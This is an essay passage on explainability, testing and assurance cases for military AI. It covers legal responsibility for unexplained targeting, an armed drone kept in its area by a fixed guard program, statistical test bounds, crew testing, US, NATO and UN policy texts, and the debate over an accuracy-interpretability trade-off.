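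In a 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, asks ten questions about whether an attack becomes unlawful if nobody can explain the system's output. One is whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how the system reaches its answers. A system may be right for the wrong reasons, like the radar-recognition networks that relied on the ground around a vehicle, and later make a disastrous mistake. Boothby also asks whether several linked AI systems could be impossible to explain as a whole, and whether an unexplained output taints the decision of a person who relies on it.

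Boothby leaves much of this open, but he doubts that states will accept a strict rule against unexplained systems, because some of the technology already exists and a state fighting for survival will want any significant advantage. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses, perhaps ten out of ten for a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

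The better view is that a missing explanation does not by itself make an attack indiscriminate. Distinction depends on whether the attacker can direct the weapon at a lawful target, and tests can provide good evidence of this for the conditions they covered. In other conditions, a commander without an explanation has little basis for believing that the weapon will distinguish a tank from a truck.

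Salmanowitz expects explanations to help testers, commanders and designers. Testers could learn the limits of a weapon's ability to distinguish civilians from combatants. Commanders could check that the weapon had counted the civilians nearby before it judged an attack proportionate. Designers could allow the weapon to fire only if its explanation met certain criteria. That safeguard could fail if the criteria were poorly chosen, and the Tornado met every one of Patriot's criteria. An explanation with low fidelity could also pass the check while the system did something else.

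The two lawyers also assign responsibility differently. Salmanowitz thinks explanations would let investigators trace a failure to whoever delegated the task to the machine, since that person would have seen in simulation how it reasoned. Boothby emphasises that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the state's legal review. In his view, more responsibility falls on the officials who approved the weapon. Both can be right about the same strike if the officials approved a poorly tested weapon and the commander used it outside its limits.

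The strike on the school in Minab shows that investigators can reach legal conclusions before the software has been explained. Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed mission found, in a non-binding finding, reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Public evidence has not established what part Maven played. Former military officials have said that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. That may be true, but it does not identify who supplied the data or who could have corrected it.

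### Whether people explain themselves any better

*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), an essay by a US Army reserve lawyer, argues that people are opaque too. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. None gave the word pair as a reason, and some said that they liked the box or that their mother used it. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. When the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected, they noticed only a quarter of the time. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred that face.

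Soldiers presumably do the same. In Afghanistan in 2011, American troops who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men building a fighting position, and called in an air attack. Kovite thinks that fear and recent experience distorted the soldiers' judgement, and that a well-designed algorithm might have avoided the mistake and given a more accurate account of its reasoning.

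Boothby replies that investigators can identify, understand and learn from human errors, but may not discover in time, or at all, what went wrong inside an AI system. Kovite's evidence weakens this reply, because lessons drawn from a false account may be wrong. But investigators do not have to rely on what people say about their own minds. Before American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. That answer shows that the speaker assumed what he should have checked, whatever he later remembered about his reasons.

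A machine has one real advantage over a human witness, because investigators can run it again. They can repeat the drone's flight without the radar signal, but they can't put a soldier back in the same situation with the same fear. Repeating the flight requires the software version and the inputs, so someone must have saved them. Kovite's argument also depends on the machine's explanation being faithful. A post hoc explanation with low fidelity is no better than a person's mistaken account of their own choice, such as "I like the Tide box."

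Human decisions are also hard to explain, which is a good reason not to demand more of a machine's explanation than investigators get from people. But it does not justify having no one who can answer for the attack, because a court can question and punish a soldier who gives a bad account of a decision but cannot do either to a drone.

### Whether explanations shift blame onto the operator

An operator who had reasons on the screen looks more responsible than one who had none. The designers can point out that the warning was there, and the commander can point out that the operator did not object. For example, the Army board thought that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the Patriot missile heading for the F/A-18. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Once investigators know that the target was a friendly jet, the signs of a mistake stand out, but at the time the director had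 to pick them out from everything else.

Hawley also considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. They cannot stay alert through long, uneventful hours, or easily maintain the broad picture they need to intervene. In his experience, officials often claim that a system is under human control when this means little more than a person sitting at the console. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. This is an improvement, but it also means that a crew with a minute to decide can be blamed for not questioning them.

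Taking explanations away would not solve this, because people can also use the machine to avoid responsibility. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a "moral buffer", in which an autonomous weapon weakens its users' sense of responsibility. A record of what the display showed can also protect an operator. The best defence of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was that their screen had shown an incoming missile and their identification check had received no reply.

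Investigators can limit hindsight bias by replaying the recorded screens, at the original speed and mixed with recordings of real attacks, to other crews who do not know the outcome. If 18 crews out of 20 also fire, the problem lies in the display, the training or the rules, and reprimanding one officer will not fix it. If only two fire, the investigators have better grounds for looking at the individual. They should also use the records to find out who higher up knew from tests that the system made such mistakes, and whether that person told the crews.

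### IEEE 7001 and what investigators should receive

A buyer can use IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineers' association IEEE approved in 2021, to specify these records before an accident. The standard grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A drone that had a clear live display but saved no data would therefore score well for users and badly for investigators.

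For investigators, the grades broadly rise from basic records of what the system did towards records of its inputs, its decisions and the reasons for those decisions. The standard does not set the grade a particular system needs. Developers can use it to specify a new system, and assessors can use it to grade an existing one.

A high grade would have helped investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown, who needed to know what the system had tracked, why it reported a missile, and which mode each battery was in. It would have done less to show who could have prevented the shootdown. A recorder inside Patriot would have captured the Army's decision to keep the batteries in automatic mode, but not the early test reports or the shortened training, which were also matters for the Army. An armed force that adopts the standard still has to preserve its own orders, test results and training records.

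It also has to show investigators and the public what it has kept. In March 2026, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school in Minab as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it. By mid-October, officials had told colleagues that they intended to withhold the investigation's report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion.

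## Explanations as evidence that a system is fit for use

After an accident, investigators will want to know why officials approved the system. The early test warnings about Patriot never reached the crews' training. An assurance case, the written argument that a system is fit for a stated use, provides a place to record such a warning where the approving official has to address it.

An assurance case contains claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the drone stays in its assigned area." Evidence can be test results, software analysis, or field records. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, which people are often tempted to leave out because it seems obvious to them. Britain's safety standard for defence equipment, Def Stan 00-56, calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system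 is safe" for a given use in a given environment.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office takes a similar approach. In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), Jane Pinelis, the office's chief of AI assurance, said that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance, with different arguments and evidence. For example, a unit that flies a drone over an empty training range can accept a weaker case than one that flies it over a town.

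### An assurance case for a drone that must stay in its area

Suppose an army wants an armed version of the reconnaissance drone. The commander will choose an area without civilians, so the drone must stay inside it. The main claim is that the drone leaves its assigned area on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000 in the stated conditions.

A learned policy chooses the drone's route. Engineers also wrote a short program, the guard, that tracks the drone's position and makes it stop and hover if it comes within 200 metres of the boundary. If the guard fails, an operator can order the drone to stop.

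| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy seldom flies at the boundary | Simulated flights and test flights | Terrain or weather that the tests left out |
| The guard stops the drone in time | Inspection of the code; flights in which testers steer the drone at the boundary | A tailwind that carries the drone more than 200 metres before it stops |
| The drone knows where it is | Flights with jammed and falsified satellite signals | A false position that no other sensor contradicts |
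| The operator steps in if the guard fails | Trials with crews under a realistic workload | A crew that is busy with another aircraft |
| Units fly the drone only in the stated conditions | Written limits, training and a check before launch | An urgent mission outside the limits |

A reviewer should focus mostly on the last column. Suppose the policy flies at the boundary on 1 flight in 100, and the guard fails 1 time in 200. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, these rates can be multiplied, and the drone leaves its area on 1 flight in 20,000, which satisfies the main claim even without the operator. But a falsified satellite position could make both fail at once. If an enemy falsifies the position on 1 flight in 1,000, and the drone leaves its area on half of those flights, then it leaves on at least 1 flight in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

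### Why testing alone falls short

The army could ignore the design and fly the drone many times. After *n* flights without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate (the 95% upper bound) is again the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

The army therefore needs about 30,000 flights without a failure to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. At 20 flights a day, that takes more than four years. If the drone leaves its area once during the trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the army needs about 47,000 flights in total.

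Even a good drone would probably fail this test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 flights would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000, nearly thirty times lower than the claim requires.

The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If 300 of the 30,000 flights took place in snow, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 1%. An army that flew half its missions in snow could not rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 200. The CDAO's 2022 sheet says that AI systems are too complex to test in all operating conditions.

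Simulation is cheaper, and a computer can run 30,000 flights overnight. But even a million simulated flights would not reveal the effect of ice on the rotors if the simulator leaves it out. The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, whereas an enemy will look for a situation in which the drone fails and then create it.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation can give reasons to expect the same behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested. The guard is the easiest part of the drone to explain, because engineers wrote it and can calculate how far the drone will travel before it stops:

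distance = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* + *e*.

Here *v* is the drone's speed over the ground, *a* is how hard it brakes, *t* is the delay before it starts to brake and *e* is the largest error in its position. Suppose it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after half a second, with a position error of up to 30 metres. At 20 metres per second it needs 90 metres. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises its ground speed to 30, and it then needs about 158 metres. It needs the full 200 metres at a ground speed of about 35, which it reaches with a tailwind of about 15.

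If no test flight had a tailwind above 8 metres per second, the flight record alone would give no basis for approving the drone in stronger wind. The formula gives one, and also predicts where the guard will fail. Testers can check the formula with a few dozen flights in tailwinds of 12 and 14 metres per second, instead of thousands in every kind of weather.

The formula also shows which assumptions matter. If ice on the rotors cut the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone would need 225 metres in a 10-metre tailwind and would cross the boundary. A team that had never flown in icy weather would know from the calculation that it had to measure braking in those conditions before approving the drone for winter.

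A learned policy is harder to explain, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose an analyst cuts the connections from the camera to the policy and finds that the drone turns away from the boundary exactly as before. This suggests that white ground will not affect how the drone keeps to its area, so the summer flights count, along with the 300 flights in snow, as evidence about winter. Cold could still drain the battery or coat the rotors with ice, so the explanation removes only one reason to treat winter as a separate case.

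### When the explanation is weak evidence

An explanation offered as evidence may be wrong, and a wrong one does the most harm where there are no tests to reveal the error. Shaya's radar networks did well in familiar scenes and badly in cluttered ones. An official who had seen a heat map that strongly highlighted the vehicle might have approved them for both kinds of scene.

High average fidelity is not enough to support a claim about rare failures. A decision tree that agrees with the drone's policy on 98% of flights is wrong about the other 2%, which is 200 times the maximum failure rate in the main claim. Even if the tree would never fly the drone out of its assigned area, the policy might do so on some of those flights.

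Validating an explanation for an assurance case takes more than the checks that a developer runs while looking for a fault. A reasonable minimum would be:

1. The team shows that the explanation depends on the trained model, and that changing the inputs it names changes the behaviour as predicted.
2. The team writes down what the explanation implies for conditions that nobody has flown in, including at least one in which the drone should fail, and only then makes the flights.
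3. A separate team tries to find conditions in which the explanation is wrong, since the developers have little incentive to look hard.
4. The assurance case names the software version that the explanation describes.

The second step is the most informative. If a developer says that only radar and battery charge affect the drone's turns, and the drone then ignores a new ridge as predicted, the explanation has passed a test that it could have failed. The same flight does not test an explanation that the developer produces afterwards.

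Even so, validation has the same limits as testing. A computer can easily compare a surrogate with the policy thirty thousand times without a flight. But the comparisons need realistic inputs, and nobody has recorded sensor data from conditions in which the drone has never flown. A single flight in snow supplies thousands of readings, which helps, but they are too similar to count as thousands of independent tests.

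Some explanations avoid this problem because they describe the structure of the system. If the guard receives no data from the camera, nothing in front of the camera can change its decision, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. For small networks, verification software can sometimes prove that no input within a stated range leads to a forbidden action. The proof does not cover the sensors that feed the network.

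An army that needs strong assurance should therefore rely as much as it can on simple parts, such as the guard, to show that the system is fit for use. Heat maps and surrogates of the learned policy are better for choosing the next tests than for replacing tests.

### Testing the crew along with the machine

The drone's assurance case also relies on an operator, so testers have to measure people as well as software. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the two usual stages of testing in the US Air Force. Developmental testing checks flight safety and technical specifications while engineers are still designing the system, and operational testing focuses on tactics and how the Air Force will use the system.

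The Pentagon divides AI testing more finely. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) presents four test frameworks, which cover the model and its data, the model inside the larger system, the people who use it, and whole missions against realistic adversaries.

Under the third framework, human systems integration, testers evaluate how well an AI capability helps people observe and orient to their environment, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. For the drone, they would measure whether the crew notices that it is heading for the boundary, understands the situation, stops it in time and still gets the pictures. An on-screen explanation belongs in the assurance case only if crews do these things better with it than without it. A survey finding that crews liked the explanation would not show this.

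The Department of Defense also wants these measurements early. In its guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Christopher Collins, who directs developmental testing, lists calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the areas that teams must test to avoid costly rework.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers should treat the human as part of the system. The paper records a session at a summit on military AI in Seoul, with speakers from American, British, Australian and Singaporean institutions. Helmer, of Johns Hopkins University, objected that militaries often assume a person will correct the machine's errors but generally do not test this, and that they tend to forget a person may also overrule the machine when it is right.

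Helmer and colleagues give an example in which a system whose AI is 95% reliable may do worse than one whose AI is 90% reliable, because users of the first struggle to make up for its mistakes while the second works well with its crew. If each decision has only two options, one right and one wrong, the team is right in a share *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r* of cases, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *r* is the share of its errors that the crew corrects, and *d* is the share of its right choices that the crew overrules.

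| Invented example | AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right choices overruled | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 95% | 20% | 5% | 91% |
| Second system | 90% | 70% | 1% | 96% |

A buyer who compared only the algorithms would choose the first system. Testers need human participants to fill in the middle columns. Helmer and colleagues estimate that most programmes can get tens of participants at best, while AI tests often need enormous numbers of trials. They would like to simulate the human part, but no one has a validated way to do so yet.

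This severely limits how much the operator can contribute to the drone's assurance case. If 30 crews each face one failure of the guard and all 30 stop the drone in time, the upper bound on the crews' failure rate is still about 3/30, or 10%. That result supports a claim that the operator reduces the risk tenfold, but not a hundredfold.

Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, added that testers should consider users' training, their mental models and whether they can meaningfully intervene when they need to. He also wanted test results to be understandable to the people who decide on a system's use. Conroy, of Queensland University of Technology, suggested adapting measures such as eye tracking and self-reported fatigue so that testers can keep using them after deployment.

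The session's audience did not fully agree with the speakers. Most participants thought that human-centred testing means testing AI with human operators in the intended setting, but more disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance. Only about a fifth worked mainly in testing, so the poll is weak evidence of what testers think, though people from law, policy and diplomacy also help to write the requirements.

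### Systems that keep learning after approval

Test results describe the version that the testers flew. If the drone's developers retrain its policy every two weeks and the unit flies it 20 times a day, each version completes at most 280 flights before it is replaced. Even if all 280 are free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the limit in the main claim. Flights of earlier versions are still evidence, but only to the extent that the new policy resembles the old one.

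Explanations also become outdated when a policy is retrained. A heat map or surrogate made for the old policy may not describe the new one, even if both policies score the same on the standard tests. Retraining could teach the drone to use a landmark that the previous version ignored, and a team that copied the old explanation into the new assurance case would not find out.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy at approval and release updates as new versions, each with its own tests. This slows adaptation when an enemy changes tactics every month. Another remedy is to let the policy learn while the guard stays fixed. The stopping distance calculation then remains valid after every update, as long as learning cannot change the drone's top speed, its braking or the guard itself. Developers can also repeat a fixed set of old tests after each update, compare the new policy with the old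 one on recorded flights, and let the unit return to the previous version.

A policy that learns in flight, with no new version released, is much harder to certify because the drone may behave differently by the time it lands. Its assurance case would have to cover every policy the learning could produce. At present, a credible case could do this only by limiting what any such policy can make the drone do.

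A system's operating conditions can change even if its software does not. Boardman says that testers must repeat their work, perhaps quickly and in the theatre of war, when a system's environment or use changes. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons can require another review by senior officials after substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or operating environment.

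Someone has to notice these changes, and American practice is uneven. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent all of them. But the office that teaches the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

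### What official texts require

Official texts call for understanding, human judgement and lawful use, but usually don't specify how much evidence is enough. The main ones are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, NATO's principle of explainability and traceability, Britain's JSP 936, and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. States are also negotiating over autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

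| Text | Wording | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Technologies "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel"; "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | In force since January 2023; the president has ordered an update |
| NATO principle | AI applications "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures" | Adopted in 2021 and kept in the revised AI strategy of 2024 |
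| JSP 936 | Applies the ministry's principle that AI systems be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", with the means to achieve this "an explicit part of system design" | Published in November 2024 |
| Article 36 | States must determine whether using a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" | Binding on parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States |
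| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No specific rules on autonomous weapons yet | Experts have two years to develop an instrument |

How much understanding the NATO and British texts require depends largely on the word "appropriately". It sensibly lets a state set a higher standard for a drone that attacks than for one that carries supplies, but it also lets a weak programme declare its own level of understanding appropriate. The British wording is stricter in one respect, because developers must plan for understanding from the start rather than simply add a heat map before the final review.

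The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is more specific about performance. One of its stated aims is to set guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. It also requires weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions, so the armed drone's main claim is close to an official requirement. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. For example, nobody has to show that the relevant personnel can predict the weapon's behaviour from the explanation they receive.

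The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and by late November no new version appeared to have come out. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, asking how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

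Congress may write part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary would find a law harder to change than a directive, but this wording would leave open what counts as appropriate.

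Legal reviewers working under Article 36 have to decide whether a weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They do not have to obtain an explanation of its software, but they need to know how the weapon behaves in the circumstances they expect. An assurance case is useful to them because it states which conditions the evidence covers. A reviewer could approve the armed drone for open country in summer and prohibit its use near towns, or in snow, until there is better evidence. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy rather than Article 36.

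Reviewers may get less time, because in 2026 the Pentagon told officials to speed up approval of systems that shoot down drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the announcement, says legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services should not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should also use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. Some of these terms may have changed, because Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

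Reusing test data is reasonable if the old and new cases are alike in the ways that affect the system's performance. A radar that detects drones over a desert base may detect them less reliably near a city, where many metal objects are moving. Officials need some account of why the system works to decide whether two cases are comparable, or whether a retrained network is a "material change". A validated explanation could help them make both decisions within a short deadline, but relying on an unvalidated one could lead them to approve an unsuitable system faster.

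International rules are still some way off. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of governmental experts two more years to develop a possible instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of the instrument but had not settled its legal nature, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

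About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no new restrictions by itself, although existing humanitarian law still applies.

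The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would differ from a duty to explain them. A well-tested weapon with an opaque network might be predictable enough to pass, while a weapon with simple, fully published rules might fail because nobody can foresee the situations it will face. States would still have to agree on how much evidence is enough to show that a weapon is predictable, and under which conditions. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

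## Whether an explainable model performs worse

If an army builds a drone from simple parts so that reviewers can follow how it works, the drone may perform worse. Many engineers assume that it will. A well-known graph of this trade-off appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the launch slides that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed in August 2016 to researchers who might join its explainable AI programme. The graph compares about a dozen kinds of model by prediction accuracy and explainability. It shows deep learning, which trains large neural networks, as highly accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as less accurate but easier to explain. The axes have no numbers, and Gunning labelled the graph "notional" because it illustrated an assumption, not measurements.

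DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), stated that there is an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote a little more cautiously that there "seems to be" one.

### DARPA's programme and its results

The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The builders followed three strategies:

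- Deep explanation changes how a neural network learns, so that it picks up features a person can recognise, or adds a second network that describes the decisions in words.
- Interpretable models have a structure that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. DARPA wanted to fund them even if their performance was "less than optimal".
- Model induction treats a trained network as a black box, experiments with its inputs, and builds an approximate model of it, as LIME does.

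Deep explanation and interpretable models can reduce accuracy because both change the model that makes the decisions. Model induction leaves the original network making the decisions, so it cannot reduce their accuracy.

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme. For the first phase, it wrote a framework within which the teams ran their own experiments. The framework called for testing each new system with full, partial and no explanations, and for testing a conventional opaque system. Comparing the new system without explanations to the conventional one shows how much worse the more explainable model performs, if at all, while comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations add. A team that skipped the version without explanations could miss a loss of accuracy, because a helpful explanation can make up for a worse model.

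Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation, that about 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked alone, some through a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

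Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. In the Australian experiments with automated advice, fuller displays mostly helped people accept correct advice, which is nearly the opposite. Turek gives no figures for the claim about explanations, so the Australian results deserve more weight.

One of the programme's techniques, Guided Zoom from the University of California, Berkeley, improved the accuracy of the AI itself. It uses an explanation method to find the parts of an image that led a network to its first answer, then compares this evidence with the evidence the network relied on during training. If the two do not match, it can correct the answer.

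| Images | Network alone | With Guided Zoom | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These gains are modest but useful, especially as the technique works best on classes that look very similar, such as variants of one aircraft. However, the network is as hard to follow as before. Guided Zoom shows that an explanation method can make an opaque model more accurate, but not that an interpretable model can do as well as an opaque one. Turek's slides repeat the 2016 graph, with the programme's own techniques added, and still label it notional.

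### The argument for a trade-off

There is a valid mathematical argument behind the graph. Let *F* be the set of all models that a team could build for a task, and let *G* be the smaller set of those that a person can follow. Let *R*(*f*) be the share of mistakes that model *f* would make over all the cases it will ever meet. Then

min *R*(*g*) over *G* ≥ min *R*(*f*) over *F*,

because every model in *G* is also in *F*. The best interpretable model can equal the best model of any kind but can never beat it. The same holds for a drone's policy, with the highest reward in place of the fewest mistakes.

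The inequality does not say how large the difference is, and it may be zero. It also compares the best possible models, which no team has. A team has a model that it trained on limited data with an imperfect method. Write *f*\* for the best model in *F*, *g*\* for the best in *G*, and *ĝ* for the interpretable model that the team ends up with. Then

*R*(*ĝ*) − *R*(*f*\*) = [*R*(*g*\*) − *R*(*f*\*)] + [*R*(*ĝ*) − *R*(*g*\*)].

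The first bracket is the performance lost by restricting the choice to interpretable models. The second is the performance lost because of limited data and imperfect training. A team that allows every model loses nothing from restriction, but it may lose more from limited data, because a larger set contains more models that fit chance patterns in the training examples.

Suppose a team uses wind, battery charge and radar signals to predict whether a drone will finish its route. In this invented example, the best possible neural network is wrong 4% of the time, and the best possible short decision tree is wrong 7% of the time.

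| Flights in the training data | Trained network | Trained tree |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% + 9% = 13% wrong | 7% + 2% = 9% wrong |
| 30,000 | 4% + 1% = 5% wrong | 7% + 0% = 7% wrong |

The tree is the better choice with records of 300 flights, but the network is better with 30,000. Armed forces often have few records of the conditions that matter most, such as flights against a new enemy radar.

A standard result in statistics shows why the size of the set matters. If a team chooses among *M* models using *n* independent examples, then with 95% confidence the measured error of every model lies within √(ln(40*M*)/(2*n*)) of its true error. With 1,000 examples, this margin is about 9 percentage points for a million models and 34 points for 10¹⁰⁰ models. With 100,000 examples, the margins shrink to about 1 point and 3 points. These are worst cases, and large neural networks usually do much better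 than these bounds. Restricting the set can therefore help, but a team can find out whether it does only by testing the models.

Restricting a model can also help when it meets conditions that differ from its training. In Shaya's radar-recognition experiments, networks that saw only the vehicle did badly in unfamiliar, cluttered scenes, but somewhat better than networks that saw the whole image. The restriction helped even though it only narrowed the range of possible networks, since a network that sees the whole image could also ignore the background. It also provides a small but perfectly faithful explanation, because the blanked part of the image cannot have influenced the answer.

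### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The cost of restriction is often close to zero because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to that of the best model:

{*f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε}.

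According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners choose ε themselves. If the best model for predicting whether a drone will succeed is wrong 10% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains all models that are wrong at most 11% of the time.

A large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why by treating each model as a point, with models that behave alike close together. It assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are about as accurate as the best one.

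Whether this applies to a military system depends on whether every complicated model is close to a simple one. That is plausible if the inputs are wind speed, battery charge and radar strength, because a few thresholds can approximate most sensible rules. It is implausible if the inputs are a million pixels and the simple models are short decision trees over single pixels, because a tank can appear anywhere in a photograph and no small set of pixels is enough to tell whether one is there.

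Large Rashomon sets are more common when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different results. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that noise makes a model's measured error vary more, so complicated models do worse on new data. The modelling team then allows only simpler models, and a larger share of these appear about equally good.

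A team can get some indication of whether a simple, accurate model exists before looking for one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) observes that many standard algorithms perform about equally well on a vast number of data sets. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a related rule of thumb that researchers suggested in 2019. If a team trains several very different kinds of model, such as a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression, and they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple, accurate model may exist.

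It may still be hard to find. CART, a popular method from 1984 for building decision trees, chooses one split at a time and never checks whether the whole tree is the best available. Newer methods search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. This search used to be impractical, but Rudin reports that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. If a comparison uses CART, a poor result may therefore reflect the weakness of that old method rather than of decision trees in general.

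Models with equal accuracy on the available data can also behave very differently elsewhere. If every ridge in the test area had a radar on it, a model that predicts the drone will turn at ridges would be as accurate there as one that predicts it will turn at radars. A team with an interpretable model can at least see which of the two it has, which it could not tell from accuracy alone.

### Rudin's claim and its limits

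Rudin argued in 2025 that for most problems with noisy outcomes and tabular data, very simple models perform about as well as complicated ones. She also thinks neural networks have made no real difference to many such problems. She argues from theory and her own experience, and builds on a paper she published in 2019.

In the 2019 paper, Rudin called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She criticised DARPA's graph because it was not drawn from data, and because it could encourage unfair comparisons between a tree-building method from 1984 and the latest neural networks. She also noted that the graph seems to assume a fixed data set. In practice, people who understand a model can notice errors in the data, correct them and train a better model.

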